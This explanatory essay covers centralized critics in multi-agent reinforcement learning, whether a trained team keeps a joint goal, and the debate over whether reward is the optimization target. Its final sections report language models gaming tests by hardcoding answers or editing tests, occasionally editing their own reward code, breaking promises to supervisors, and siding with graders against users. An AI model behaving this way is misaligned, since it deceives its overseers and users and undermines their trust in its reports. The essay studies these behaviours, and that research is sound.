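# The discarded centralized critic and the claim that a team's goal is held only in training

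## How a centralized critic trains a team, and what is left when the team runs

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program, called an agent, takes actions in a real or simulated environment, and a number called the reward scores what happens. A learning rule changes the agent so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents share a single reward, which scores the team as a whole. Researchers have applied it to warehouse robots, traffic signals and power grids, and more recently to groups of language models that write code or search the web together.

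Many of these teams learn with a centralized critic, a neural network that takes in information from the whole team and estimates how much reward the team will collect from then on. During training, this estimate is used to update every agent. Engineers remove the critic before the team runs, and each agent then works from its own information. Whether the team still has a joint goal depends in part on what the critic did and on what remains after its removal.

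### The team's problem in symbols

The standard formal model is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, which Amato (2026) describes in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. At each step, the environment is in some state s, which the agents do not observe directly. Every agent i picks an action aᵢ at the same time, and these actions form the joint action a. The environment then moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the old state and the joint action, and each agent receives its own observation. The reward function R(s, a) assigns one number to the state and joint action, and the problem is cooperative because all the agents share that number.

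One observation rarely settles what the state is, so each agent keeps a record. Its local history hᵢ is the sequence of its own past actions and observations. The rewards are not part of it. The agent's policy, or actor, is written πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ), the probability that agent i takes action aᵢ after history hᵢ. In practice the actor is usually a neural network with some form of memory that condenses the history. If h stands for all the local histories together, the team's joint policy is a product:

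π(a | h) = π₁(a₁ | h₁) × π₂(a₂ | h₂) × … × πₙ(aₙ | hₙ)

The product form means that each agent can take another agent's history into account only through its own observations.

Training aims to raise the joint objective, written J. It is the expected discounted sum of the shared rewards:

J = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here rₜ is the team's reward at step t, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. E is the average over the randomness in the environment and in the actors' choices. The return is the discounted sum of rewards from a given step onward. J is defined for the whole set of actors, so the effect on J of changing one actor's weights depends on how the other actors behave.

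In Dec-Tiger, a small textbook problem, two agents face two doors with a tiger behind one of them, so the environment has only two states. An agent can listen, which gives it a noisy clue about the tiger's side, or open a door. An agent whose history contains ten clues in a row for the left door should behave differently from one that has heard nothing, even though the tiger may be in the same place in both cases.

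Training one central controller for the whole team and then splitting it into separate agents seldom works, because almost every central policy makes one agent's action depend on what another has observed, which separate agents can't reproduce. Amato illustrates the gap with four agents, four actions each, five possible observations and ten steps. There are roughly 10 to the power of 23.5 million different sets of deterministic local policies, while for a central controller the exponent itself has 29 digits. The usual methods therefore train separate actors from the start and centralize only the components used to train them.

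### One step of training

The simplest algorithm of this type has one actor per agent and one shared critic, Q̂(h, a). The critic takes the joint history h and the joint action a, and estimates the team's return if the agents take a now and follow their current policies afterwards. The hat marks Q̂ as a learned approximation of the true value Q(h, a).

A step begins with each actor drawing an action from its own probabilities. The environment changes, every agent gets a new observation, and the training program records one reward r for the team. The actors then draw their next actions a′ at the new histories h′. At this point the program has two estimates of the same return. The old one is Q̂(h, a). The new one is r + γQ̂(h′, a′), which ought to be slightly better because it contains one reward that the team really received. The gap between them is the temporal-difference error:

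δ = r + γQ̂(h′, a′) − Q̂(h, a)

Suppose the old estimate was 4, the reward is 1, the next estimate is 6 and γ is 0.9. Then δ is 1 + 5.4 − 4, or 2.4. The program adjusts the critic's weights so that its estimate for (h, a) moves part of the way from 4 to 6.4. Over many episodes, this regression brings the critic's estimates close to the team's expected return under its current way of playing.

The same step changes the actors. For each agent i the program moves the actor's weights along

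Q̂(h, a) ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ)

The second factor is the direction to change the weights to make the action just taken more probable. The critic's estimate sets how far to change them. Actions with high estimates get a larger push than actions with low ones, and since an actor's probabilities must sum to one, the better actions become more probable and the worse ones less. If the critic is accurate, the average change over many steps is proportional to the gradient of J with respect to agent i's weights. Given suitable assumptions about exploration and learning rates, the procedure converges to a local optimum, a set of actors that no small change would improve, though much better teams may exist.

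The raw estimate is a noisy multiplier. In the example, a value of 4 pushes the chosen actions up even if the team normally gets 5 from that position. Most implementations therefore subtract V(h), the team's average return from the joint history h, and use the difference, called the advantage:

A(h, a) = Q(h, a) − V(h)

V(h) does not depend on the action, so subtracting it leaves the average direction of the update unchanged and usually makes individual updates less erratic. Many programs learn an estimate V̂ of the average return instead of Q, and use r + γV̂(h′) − V̂(h) as a sample of the advantage. A positive result makes every agent's latest action more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. In the basic algorithm, all the agents get the same number, regardless of who was responsible for the outcome.

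The word "centralized" describes the critic's inputs. The critic estimates the value of the separate actors as they are, each limited to its own history, rather than scoring them against an ideal central controller. Its output is never an input to an actor. It affects an actor only through the size and sign of the changes to that actor's weights, so engineers can remove the critic without altering any action probabilities. Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024) write in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that because only training needs the critic, "it can be discarded once the actors are fully trained". Amato likewise describes it as "discarded during execution".

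### Why the critic may take in more than the actors

This arrangement is called centralized training with decentralized execution (CTDE). It relies on training normally happening away from where the team will run, most often in a simulator. A simulator holds the true state of its environment and every agent's observations, so passing them to the critic is easy. Only the actors are restricted to local histories, because they have to run later on separate robots or in separate processes.

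Centralized training for decentralized execution (CTDE) is older than deep learning. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, traces it to the theory of team decisions in the 1950s and 1960s, and then to work on planning in Dec-POMDPs, where a planner worked out a solution for the whole team and gave each member its part. He counts a method as CTDE if it learns from something that will be unavailable at execution, such as a joint value estimate or the other agents' policies. To his knowledge, nobody has formally defined the term.

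A critic that sees the true state can train agents badly if it does not also see their histories. Some well-known algorithms use such a state-only critic. In Dec-Tiger, it has just two values to learn, one for each position of the tiger. Its estimate cannot rise as clues accumulate, so listening appears to gain nothing, and training pushes the agents toward guessing which door to open. Lyu and colleagues proved that state-only critics can bias the actors' updates in partially observable problems. A critic that takes in both the state and the histories avoids this bias. State-only critics still often do well on popular benchmarks, which the same researchers attribute to how little is hidden from the agents in those benchmarks.

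The benefits of centralization are mostly practical. In theory, a decentralized critic, which takes in one agent's history and action but still estimates the team's return, gives the same update on average as a centralized one. But its estimates can become outdated as the other agents change their behaviour. A centralized critic is less prone to this problem, but it makes the actors' updates noisier and becomes hard to learn when the team is large.

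### What goes and what stays

With the basic algorithm, the contents of the system before and after the end of training are as follows.

| Component | In training | At execution |
|---|---|---|
| Centralized critic | Estimates the team's return | Absent |
| Reward signal | Enters every update | Absent from the agents' inputs |
| True state and joint history | Available to the critic | Available to no agent |
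| Learning rule | Changes the weights | Absent |
| Actors' weights | Change at each update | Present and fixed |
| Local memory | Holds the agent's own history | Present, and works as before |

An operator can still measure how well the running team does, and may well keep a score, but the score doesn't affect the agents because neither their inputs nor their weights depend on it. Even with fixed weights, an actor with memory keeps responding to what it observes. For example, a Dec-Tiger agent that learned to listen before opening a door will still open different doors after different clues.

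The agents can also communicate at execution if the task provides for it. A message counts as an action of the agent that sends it and an observation of the agent that receives it, so exchanging messages requires no central component.

### The main algorithms

MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient, 2017) is one of two algorithms that brought centralized critics into wide use. It handles continuous actions such as steering angles. Each actor outputs one definite action, and training updates the actor using the slope of the critic's estimate with respect to that action. The original method also covers competing agents by training a separate critic for each agent, using that agent's own reward.

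COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, 2018) estimates each agent's contribution, which is hard to tell from a single team-wide number. For each agent, it holds the other agents' actions fixed and averages the critic's estimates over all the actions that agent could have taken, weighted by the actor's probabilities. It then subtracts this average from the estimate for the action the agent took, and the difference is the agent's advantage. If an agent had two equally likely actions, with estimates of 4 for the one it took and 0 for the other, the average is 2 and its advantage is 2.

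MAPPO (multi-agent proximal policy optimization, 2022) keeps the shared critic and limits how much a single batch of experience can change an actor. According to Amato, newer methods have largely replaced MADDPG and COMA, and some form of MAPPO is now the most widely used centralized-critic method. All three drop the entire critic at execution.

Value-decomposition methods discard less after training, and they have no separate actor. Each agent has a network that produces an action value Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) for each available action. Training combines these values into one joint estimate and fits it to the team's reward. VDN (value decomposition networks, 2017) adds the values. QMIX (2018) passes them through a mixing network whose weights depend on the true state. These weights are kept non-negative, so a rise in one agent's value can never lower the joint estimate. When each agent picks its own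 highest-valued action, the team therefore picks the joint action with the highest joint estimate.

Because of that property, the agents can run without the combining part. At execution, engineers leave out QMIX's mixing network and the true state it took as input. Each agent keeps its own network and takes the action to which that network assigns the highest value. VDN has only a sum to leave out. Agents trained with either method therefore still compute action values learned from the team's reward, which the actors of MADDPG, COMA and MAPPO do not explicitly compute.

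### Teams of language models

The practice has carried over to agents built on large language models. In Amato's account of this work, an agent's observation is the prompt it receives, its action is the complete response it writes, and the team shares one reward. The agent's local history is the dialogue so far.

In *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (October 2026), Chen, Liu and Amato train such teams on Minecraft building tasks, web search and software tool use. They use a Dec-POMDP with the joint objective J and fit the critic by temporal-difference regression as described above. They add a small recurrent network, the belief encoder, which summarizes what each agent can observe. The actor receives its own agent's summary, and the critic receives the summaries of all agents. During training, two extra output layers predict hidden facts about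 the task and the partner's actions, and the correct answers come from the environment's internal state, which no agent can observe.

At execution, Chen and colleagues discard the critic and both output layers. Each agent keeps its language model, its own history and the belief encoder. The critic's regression error was one of the signals that trained the encoder, so a network partly shaped by the critic's training keeps running after the critic is gone, though it uses only the individual agent's information.

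*Reinforcement Learning-Augmented LLM Agents for Collaborative Decision Making and Performance Optimization* (Qiu, Xu and Yue, 2025) describes teams that split writing and programming tasks among roles such as planner, coder and reviewer. The joint reward combines quality and speed with penalties for redundant messages and rule violations. During training, the critic receives the full transcript and the logs of every tool. When the team runs, the critic is removed, and each agent receives only a portion of the current document or code, a short summary of the team's decisions and a limited stretch of history. A separate monitor can still pause the team when it detects an unproductive loop, so removing the critic need not remove all oversight of the team as a whole.

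Many language-model teams never had a critic. In well-known systems such as AutoGen and MetaGPT, people wrote the rules of interaction by hand, and the agents do not learn from a shared reward. Other teams learn from a shared reward without a critic. MAGRPO, for instance, samples a group of responses and compares their returns. In a comparison Amato reports, MAGRPO did about as well as training with critics on short tasks with frequent rewards, but a centralized critic did considerably better on long tasks with rare rewards.

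## The argument that the joint goal existed only in training

Once engineers have removed the critic, the actors may still cooperate well, but they have no component whose job is to measure how well. One could argue from this that the team's joint goal, a high value of J, existed only during training. The argument has four steps:

1. During training, only the centralized critic represents how well the team as a whole is doing.
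2. Engineers remove the critic before execution, and nothing replaces it.
3. A system holds a goal only if something in the system represents that goal and steers behaviour by it.
4. Therefore, the running team does not hold the joint goal.

This argument is a reconstruction, and no published work appears to contain all of it. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) comes closest, reaching a similar conclusion about trained policies in general by a different argument.

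### The case for the argument

Step 2 is the least controversial, since discarding the critic is standard practice. *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Robot Coordination under Communication Loss* (2026) is a recent example. Several groups of robots share a task, and each group has a coordinator that controls its robots using their state and any information that arrives from the other groups. After training, the designers discard the critic and fix the parameters of the policies and of the networks that predict messages between groups. The groups still exchange information as they work, but there is no global coordinator, and no component estimates the return of the whole fleet.

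Once their weights are frozen, the actors no longer respond to changes in the team's reward. Suppose designers train the two Dec-Tiger agents with a reward for opening the door that has no tiger behind it, freeze the actors' weights, and then reverse the reward so that the team scores points for opening the tiger's door. The reward no longer reaches the actors, so every action probability stays the same. The agents keep listening for the tiger and opening the safe door, and the team's expected return under the new reward is terrible. If the designers had reversed the reward before training, the actors would have learned to look for the tiger.

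Kenton and colleagues built a formal theory on this kind of difference. Roughly, they define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. In one of their examples, a mouse in the middle of three squares can go left or right. Ice makes it slip the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. By going right, the mouse gets the cheese 70% of the time. If the probability that the cheese is on the right falls to 0.1, a mouse that learns of the change goes left and still succeeds 70% of the time, while a mouse with a fixed habit of going right succeeds only 30% of the time. Kenton and colleagues point out that, by this test, the process of training a policy by reinforcement learning counts as an agent, but the policy it produces generally does not, because it can no longer adapt.

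It seems easier to attribute a goal to a thermostat than to the team. A thermostat stores a set point, say 20 degrees, compares the room's temperature with it, and switches the heater on or off. If someone turns the dial to 23, the thermostat behaves differently at once, with no redesign. The frozen Dec-Tiger team has no such setting for its joint objective, so the designers would have to retrain the actors to make them serve a new one.

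But a thermostat also fails Kenton and colleagues' test. If an electrician rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is too cold, which makes the room colder. The thermostat has a stored target, but it does not adapt when its actions have different effects. (Its designers would have adapted, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent.) The contrast between the thermostat and the team therefore depends on a view of goals that gives weight to stored targets, which step 3 supplies.

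### What it takes to hold a goal

Step 3 is a version of the representational account of goals. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) describes the mechanism behind this account, in which a system compares an inner state that represents the goal with its actual situation, then changes the situation to reduce the difference. The inner state need not be conscious. Cognitive scientists commonly attribute unconscious representations to parts of organisms, and a set point could count as a very simple representation.

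The requirement that the representation steer behaviour matters because, according to Ward (2026), a physical state is a representation only if it plays a particular functional role in the system that contains it. The formula for J engraved on the side of a warehouse robot would mean something to an engineer, but it would have no function in the robot. A critic does have a role in the training system, because the learning rule uses its output to change the actors.

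Step 3 also fits a common intuition about designed objects. In an online comment, Steve distinguishes things that have explicit goals for the future from things built to serve a goal. A sandwich is only the second kind, because its maker wanted it to be tasty and nutritious but it has no goals itself. Steve says he is both kinds, since natural selection shaped him for reproductive fitness and he also wants his children to have good lives. So the fact that designers built a team to maximize J does not show whether the team itself has that goal.

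Okasha gives a reason to look inside a system instead of relying on its behaviour. A salmon can be heading for the stream where it was born even if the stream has dried up. An inner representation of the stream could explain that goal, but an account based only on what the salmon reaches could not identify it. He considers inner representation the most promising basis for treating goals as objective features of the world, but he is unsure whether it covers all the cases biologists want to include. Other philosophers reject the idea that a goal requires an inner representation. Ernest Nagel located goals in how flexibly and persistently a system reaches an end, and Daniel Dennett doubted that there is a sharp line between having a goal and behaving as if one had it. Anyone who accepts a view like theirs can reject the argument at step 3, whether or not the critic is discarded.

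### Three meanings of "represents the joint objective"

Even if step 3 is true, the argument works only if "represents" has the same meaning throughout, and the word could mean at least three things.

"Joint goal" could refer to the reward function. In Dec-Tiger, this is the part of the simulator that adds points for opening the safe door and subtracts points for opening the other. Together with the discount factor, it defines success for the team.

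It could also refer to an estimate of return under the present actors. After a given pair of histories, the critic might output 4, meaning that these two agents will collect about 4 points on average from there. An equally accurate estimate for a less skilled pair would be lower.

Or it could refer to an aim that guides action, a state that makes the system choose some actions over others because of what they lead to. The salmon's representation of its stream would be an example.

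*Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) describes a related division in standard reinforcement learning between a state representation, which covers what is the case, and a reward function, which covers what is desirable. The critic's output doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it is a forecast, but one of how much reward the team will get.

Step 1 is about an estimate, since the critic predicts how well the team will do. It would be false if it were about the reward function, which belongs to the simulator and only passes its numbers to the training program. Step 3 requires an aim. The argument therefore infers the loss of an aim from the loss of an estimate, but a system can lose one without losing the other, just as a driver still has a destination when the navigation screen stops showing the expected arrival time.

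A defender could make the conclusion follow by changing step 1 to say that, during training, only the critic contains the aim of high joint return. But this premise is much harder to defend, because it is doubtful that a predictor of return contains such an aim at all, and the premise also claims that nothing else contains it.

Without that word, the argument would fail, because if two parts of a system carry the same aim, removing one leaves the aim in place. Even if step 1 is about measuring performance rather than about aims, the critic is not the only part of the training system that measures it. In the warehouse system, the critic's estimate is only a baseline that the training program subtracts from the total reward the fleet actually received. That total comes from the recorded rewards and would be available without a critic.

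Like MAGRPO, decentralized REINFORCE works without a critic. Amato describes it as a basis for later policy-gradient methods. After an episode ends, the program adds up the team's rewards from each step onward and uses the totals to adjust each actor. The training objective is the same J.

The defender can reply that the recorded rewards are also missing at execution, and can widen step 1 to cover the whole training apparatus: the critic, the reward function, the records and the learning rule. This is fair, but the widened premise still has to exclude the actors, which are the one part of the system that training was meant to change and that engineers keep. Removing the critic provides no evidence about whether the actors' weights contain anything that functions as an aim. Researchers would have to study the actors to find out.

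### A weak conclusion and a strong one

The statement that the running team "does not hold the joint goal" can mean two things. In the weak sense, the team has no component at run time that scores how the whole team is doing and so affects what it does. In the strong sense, the team does not pursue joint return.

The weak conclusion follows almost directly from step 2 and doesn't need a theory of goals. It holds for the standard versions of MADDPG, COMA and MAPPO. But it covers only components that engineers built in, since an actor's hidden layers might have learned to do something similar.

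VDN is a closer case because each agent still computes values for its own actions at execution, but Amato notes that these individual values do not estimate any particular return, because training fits only their sum. For example, 7 and −3 add up to 4, and so do 2 and 2. An agent that computes a 7 can't tell from it how the team is doing, and at execution nothing adds the values together.

In practice, the weak conclusion means that the agents will not detect a collapse in the team's results if each agent's own observations look normal. Designers who want the team to respond to such a collapse have to add something, such as a monitor that can pause the agents.

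The strong conclusion has to rest on a claim about the actors. Suppose learning has stopped, but for one more hour the critic stays loaded and writes its estimates to a log file that no actor reads. When the engineers then delete the critic, the log stops and the actors behave exactly as before. The deletion therefore doesn't change whether the team is pursuing joint return.

Kenton and colleagues' definition does imply that the actors lose an important ability, the ability to adapt, when training ends, but they lose it because their weights stop changing. The Dec-Tiger actors could still have adapted to the reversed reward if the designers had deleted the critic and continued training with REINFORCE, but not if the designers had kept the critic and frozen the weights.

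The running team also has a definite level of joint performance. Lyu and colleagues note that an environment and a set of policies together determine the probabilities of everything that can happen. J therefore has an exact value for the frozen actors, even though none of them calculates it, and training adjusted their weights to make it high. A high J does not by itself mean the team is pursuing it. In an example from Kenton and colleagues, a rock that happens to fit a pipe perfectly is ideal for stopping the water, but it isn't trying to. The team differs from the rock because training produced its fit, though philosophers disagree about how much that matters.

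An animal example retold by Okasha may be closer to the team's situation. *Portia* spiders reach their prey by long detours, during which they lose sight of it. Experiments showed that they follow a simple rule based on the horizontal lines in their field of vision, although they seem to survey the terrain and plan a route. It would be a mistake to credit the spider with a plan, but it is natural to say that it is hunting. A team of actors could likewise have no inner measure of joint success and still act in ways that reliably produce it. Step 3 implies that such a team would not have the goal, so the strong conclusion is no more secure than that step.

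The changed-reward experiment does not settle the matter either. Suppose a company secretly changes its bonus scheme and a salesperson carries on as before. This shows that she isn't responding to the new scheme, but not that she never had the goal of earning the old bonus. Frozen actors that had fully absorbed the original joint objective would also carry on as before. If the actors are language models, the designers could describe the new reward in the prompt, and the same weights might then produce different behaviour.

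Animal psychologists use a fairer test. In a version that Okasha reports from Anthony Dickinson's work, a rat learns to press a lever for a reward, and the experimenter then conditions it to find that reward unattractive. If the rat keeps pressing the lever, Dickinson classes the behaviour as a habit. A comparable test for a team would let the actors observe that opening the safe door now makes the team lose points. Many frozen actors would probably keep opening it, since nothing in their training prepared them for such evidence. That result would support the strong conclusion better than removing the critic does.

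## The claim that reward is not the optimization target

The strong conclusion, that a running team does not pursue joint return, depends on a claim about trained actors. Alignment researchers have debated one such claim since 2022, mostly for single agents. Turner (2022) argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that training an agent with reward does not generally produce an agent that tries to get reward. If he is right, a team's actors probably don't pursue joint return for its own sake either, but the critic's removal is not the reason.

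### Reward as an update to the network

Turner, who wrote his doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning, asks readers to check what the mathematics of training does. REINFORCE changes a policy's weights θ in the same way as the basic critic algorithm, but with the recorded return G in place of the critic's estimate:

Δθ = αG ∇ log π(a | h)

Here α is a small learning rate, and G appears only as a multiplier. The policy never receives G as an input, and no term in the formula favours a network that represents G. Turner describes the effect of training this way when he writes that "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". If a robot drops a can into a bin and collects reward, the update makes that action more probable after that history and tends to strengthen whatever computations produced it.

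Turner thinks the word "reward" misleads people because it suggests pleasure, and he proposes "cognition-updater" as a replacement. In his example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a trash can. At those moments, the robot's network is mostly processing information about trash, cans and arm movements, so the updates strengthen its tendency to find trash and put it away. Later the robot learns that the button causes the updates. It could now seize the button, but no past update has strengthened a tendency to seek updates, so he sees no reason to expect that it will.

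The account is partly speculative. Turner concedes that gradient updates may not fit the English concepts he uses to describe them. In November 2022 he corrected the essay's original claim that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, which is not true of policy-gradient methods in general. He replaced it with the weaker claim that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations.

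He denies that training will usually produce a "reward optimizer", an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. Such an agent would rather receive the reward for eating pizza than eat the pizza. It need not represent reward explicitly. If designers gave the Dec-Tiger team a third option that raises the score without opening a door, reward optimizers would take it once they knew what it did, while agents that had come to care about opening the safe door would ignore it. In ordinary training, which lacks this option, the two kinds of team behave alike.

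Turner thinks reward optimizers are possible. If someone eats pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be, the brain may strengthen that thought, and over time the person may come to care about reward for its own sake. He believes some people do. In artificial agents, he expects this to be a weaker, secondary motive that forms only after training has built others. He sees no special reason for a young agent to think about reward from the start, just as he sees none for a robot trained in a blue room to start out thinking that putting trash away makes the wall blue, even though both thoughts would go along with reward in training.

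### Reward and what the designers want

Turner also sees reward as a schedule of reinforcement that designers use to build useful behaviour, not as a utility function that ranks outcomes by how good they are. The clearest case is reward shaping, where designers may give a robot points for approaching trash. They don't value the approach in itself, but the points help the robot learn the rest of the job.

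The designers of a Dec-Tiger team could add points for listening because agents that listen learn to open the right door sooner. J would then include those points. If they were large enough, the team with the highest J would listen forever and never open a door. So even if a team's "joint goal" were to maximize J, that goal could differ from the task its designers wanted done.

Philosophers face a related problem when they ask what reward corresponds to in people and animals. Standard reinforcement learning uses reward both to update the agent's estimates and as the quantity the agent is supposed to maximize. De Font-Reaulx (2026) separated these two roles in *Evidentialism about Reward*, a talk on natural agents. He proposed that reward signals are evidence about a further quantity, "basic value", which the mind estimates. Similarly, light on the retina changes a viewer's estimate of how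 far away an object is, but the viewer is estimating the distance, not the light.

In his formal version, a hidden parameter determines basic value, and the agent receives only noisy signals of that value. Ordinary temporal-difference learning still reaches the right values if it uses a table with an entry for every state and the signals are correct on average. It fails if the signals are systematically misleading, as when sugar triggers reward but basic value lies in healthy eating. Such an agent has a reason not to manufacture reward signals, because they would be false evidence about what it is trying to achieve.

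De Font-Reaulx and Turner agree that reward is not the target. De Font-Reaulx thinks reward is always a signal about some target, while Turner doesn't think it has to be about anything. On either view, a policy can still have an aim after the reward signals stop, just as a person who closes her eyes still has a belief about how far away the wall is.

### The argument from selection

The most natural objection to Turner is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, so it should produce agents that want reward. His short reply is that the same reasoning would wrongly predict that animals aim at reproductive fitness, because evolution selected for it.

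Suppose a robot gets reward if and only if it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room. Selecting for reward then selects equally strongly for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. Now suppose policy A heads for the goal because it is the goal, and policy B heads for it because B predicts reward there. If A and B assign the same probabilities to actions after every history that comes up in training, they collect the same rewards on average, so J(A) = J(B) and selecting by J does not favor B over A.

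When a policy that seeks reward and one that does not earn the same score, selection on that score favors neither. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses the same point to argue that reward-seeking may be hard to remove. A policy that correctly anticipates what the grader will reward gets full marks, so further training cannot penalize it for its motive. Turner's reply therefore refutes the argument that selection must produce reward optimizers, but it does not show that they are unlikely. Which policy emerges depends on factors other than the score, mainly the computations the network already contains. Turner makes a similar point in a footnote, suggesting that updates more easily follow a network's existing concepts.

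Convergence theorems do not establish that a well-trained real agent must pursue reward, because they assume that learning covers every state and action. A real agent that tried everything at least once would soon destroy itself. Under that assumption, an agent can learn to pursue distant rewards. Value iteration, for example, keeps a table of values for all states and repeatedly passes value back from each state to the states that lead to it. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 100 is still worth about 35 from ten steps away, so an agent that must choose will pass up a nearby reward of 20 to get it. In Turner's example, the most rewarding thing in the world is a drug on another continent, and after enough passes through the table, the agent sets off to get it. The guarantee for actor-critic training is weaker in any case, since it covers convergence only to a local optimum.

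Turner adds that an intelligent agent that values something other than reward would have a reason to avoid becoming a reward optimizer. A robot that cares about clearing trash, and understands how its training works, can predict that pressing its own reward button would train it to press the button instead of clearing trash. His colleague Quintin Pope pointed out that the robot might still want control of the button, to stop anyone from changing its values. That might look much like reward-seeking, though the motive is different. The argument applies only to agents that already have stable values and understand how they are trained, which excludes most of the actors discussed so far.

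### How far the claim extends

In September 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, and named PPO and REINFORCE. A model-free method trains the policy directly from experience, without learning to predict the environment's responses and planning with those predictions. The essay therefore applies to COMA and MAPPO (the multi-agent form of PPO), but not to VDN and QMIX, which train action values instead of a policy. Turner accepts that the choice of algorithm might affect what a trained agent aims at, but he doesn't think it affects his claim that reward is not a utility function, as long as the algorithm uses reward to make local updates.

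Some critics object that the note concedes too much. In their view, the essay covers a narrow and outdated class of agents, while the learners that matter, people and language models, do optimize reward. The objection is partly right. Developers commonly train language models with policy-gradient methods, so the algorithm doesn't place these models outside the essay's argument. The important difference is that a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about reward, graders and reinforcement learning before it receives its first reward. Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not yet analysed this case.

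Turner has since withdrawn one of his arguments. He had reasoned that reward-seeking could become an agent's main goal only if it took hold early in training, when the agent would not yet know what reward was. That may be true of a robot that starts from random weights, but a language model already has the concept, so thoughts about reward can occur from the first episode, and updates can strengthen them. Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, though he still expects that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce it by itself.

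Critics point mainly to language models that cheat by writing programs that contain the expected test answers instead of solving the problem. Turner responds that "reward hacking" covers two different behaviours. In specification gaming, a system satisfies the literal task in an unintended way, such as by copying in the test answers. In reward optimization, it tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for example by rewriting the function that computes its score. He considers almost all the cheating seen so far to be specification gaming. Anthropic researchers trained models to game easier tasks, then gave them a chance to edit their own reward code, and the models very rarely did so. This is some evidence for his view, but an agent could also seek reward without tampering, by doing whatever it expects to score well.

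Turner says a credible published result would prove him wrong if it met certain conditions. Given a clear choice between getting more reward without completing the task and completing the task without more reward, the system would have to choose the reward more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks. The behaviour would have to come from standard reinforcement learning, not from instructions or demonstrations. The system would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by deceiving whatever assigns the reward. This last condition makes the prediction safer than the essay's title suggests, because even a model that always produced whatever its grader rewarded would not count against Turner if it left the grading process alone.

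Reward is a target for the researchers who design training algorithms, because they want policies that score highly and judge their methods partly by those scores. Turner can agree, because his claim is about the policies that training produces. Kenton and colleagues similarly distinguished the training process from the finished policy.

### Do language models pursue their graders' approval?

A model that pursues approval from its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, will behave identically to one that pursues what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, distinguished between the two by changing what a model believes about its grader.

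The researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, including style guides, news articles and meeting transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones. In the other's, the preferences are reversed. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and counted quotation marks. They gave the grader and the leadership opposite preferences because, in early trials that described only one authority's taste, the models inferred that the others shared it.

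Their measure compares the rates of a behaviour in the two copies:

Δ = logit(R₁) − logit(R₂), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

R₁ is the rate of the behaviour when the documents say that the grader wants it, and R₂ is the rate when they say that the grader wants the opposite. A positive Δ means that the model's behaviour shifts towards what the documents say the grader wants. The logit keeps the measure usable when one of the rates is close to 0 or 1.

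The researchers applied the method to four saved versions (checkpoints) from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the models' tendency to side with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law grew during the run. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set those three against one another. The growth was clear on some evaluations and uncertain on others.

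The starkest result came from a test of honesty in which the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, and then finds that it needs the tool to finish the job. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time if its documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time if they said that the grader rewards honesty. For an early checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%. By the formula above, Δ is about 4.2 for the late checkpoint and 0.7 for the early one. The documents did not teach the late checkpoint to lie, since it broke its promise about as often as 87% of the time before it read them. Its behaviour changed because it learned that the grader preferred honesty.

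Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to pass by editing the tests. On one question of coding style, the average shift toward the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned edited tests, so the training had apparently taught these models something more general than how to edit tests.

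The evidence comes from only one training run of one model family and from mostly short tasks, and fine-tuning on invented documents may change a model in unintended ways. It also doesn't refute Turner. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking to the degree that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards, whether it wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. Turner's reward optimizer has to prefer reward to the task, but doesn't have to represent reward at all. One half of the honesty test does resemble a choice between reward and the task, since the late checkpoint usually left the task unfinished when its documents said that the grader rewards honesty. But a model may also keep a promise for reasons of its own, and the researchers suspect that the documents made honesty more salient in both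 conditions.

Other transcripts come closer to the choice Turner describes. In one, a user asked for an odd number, a block of metadata showed that the grader rewarded even ones, and a late o3 checkpoint gave an even number. On evaluations designed to bring out such behaviour, the early and late checkpoints took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42% of transcripts, well short of 70%, and most of these actions did not tamper with the reward signal itself. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated a large security incident in July 2026 and concluded, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that the AI agents involved seemed mainly to want to understand how an evaluation's scorer worked.

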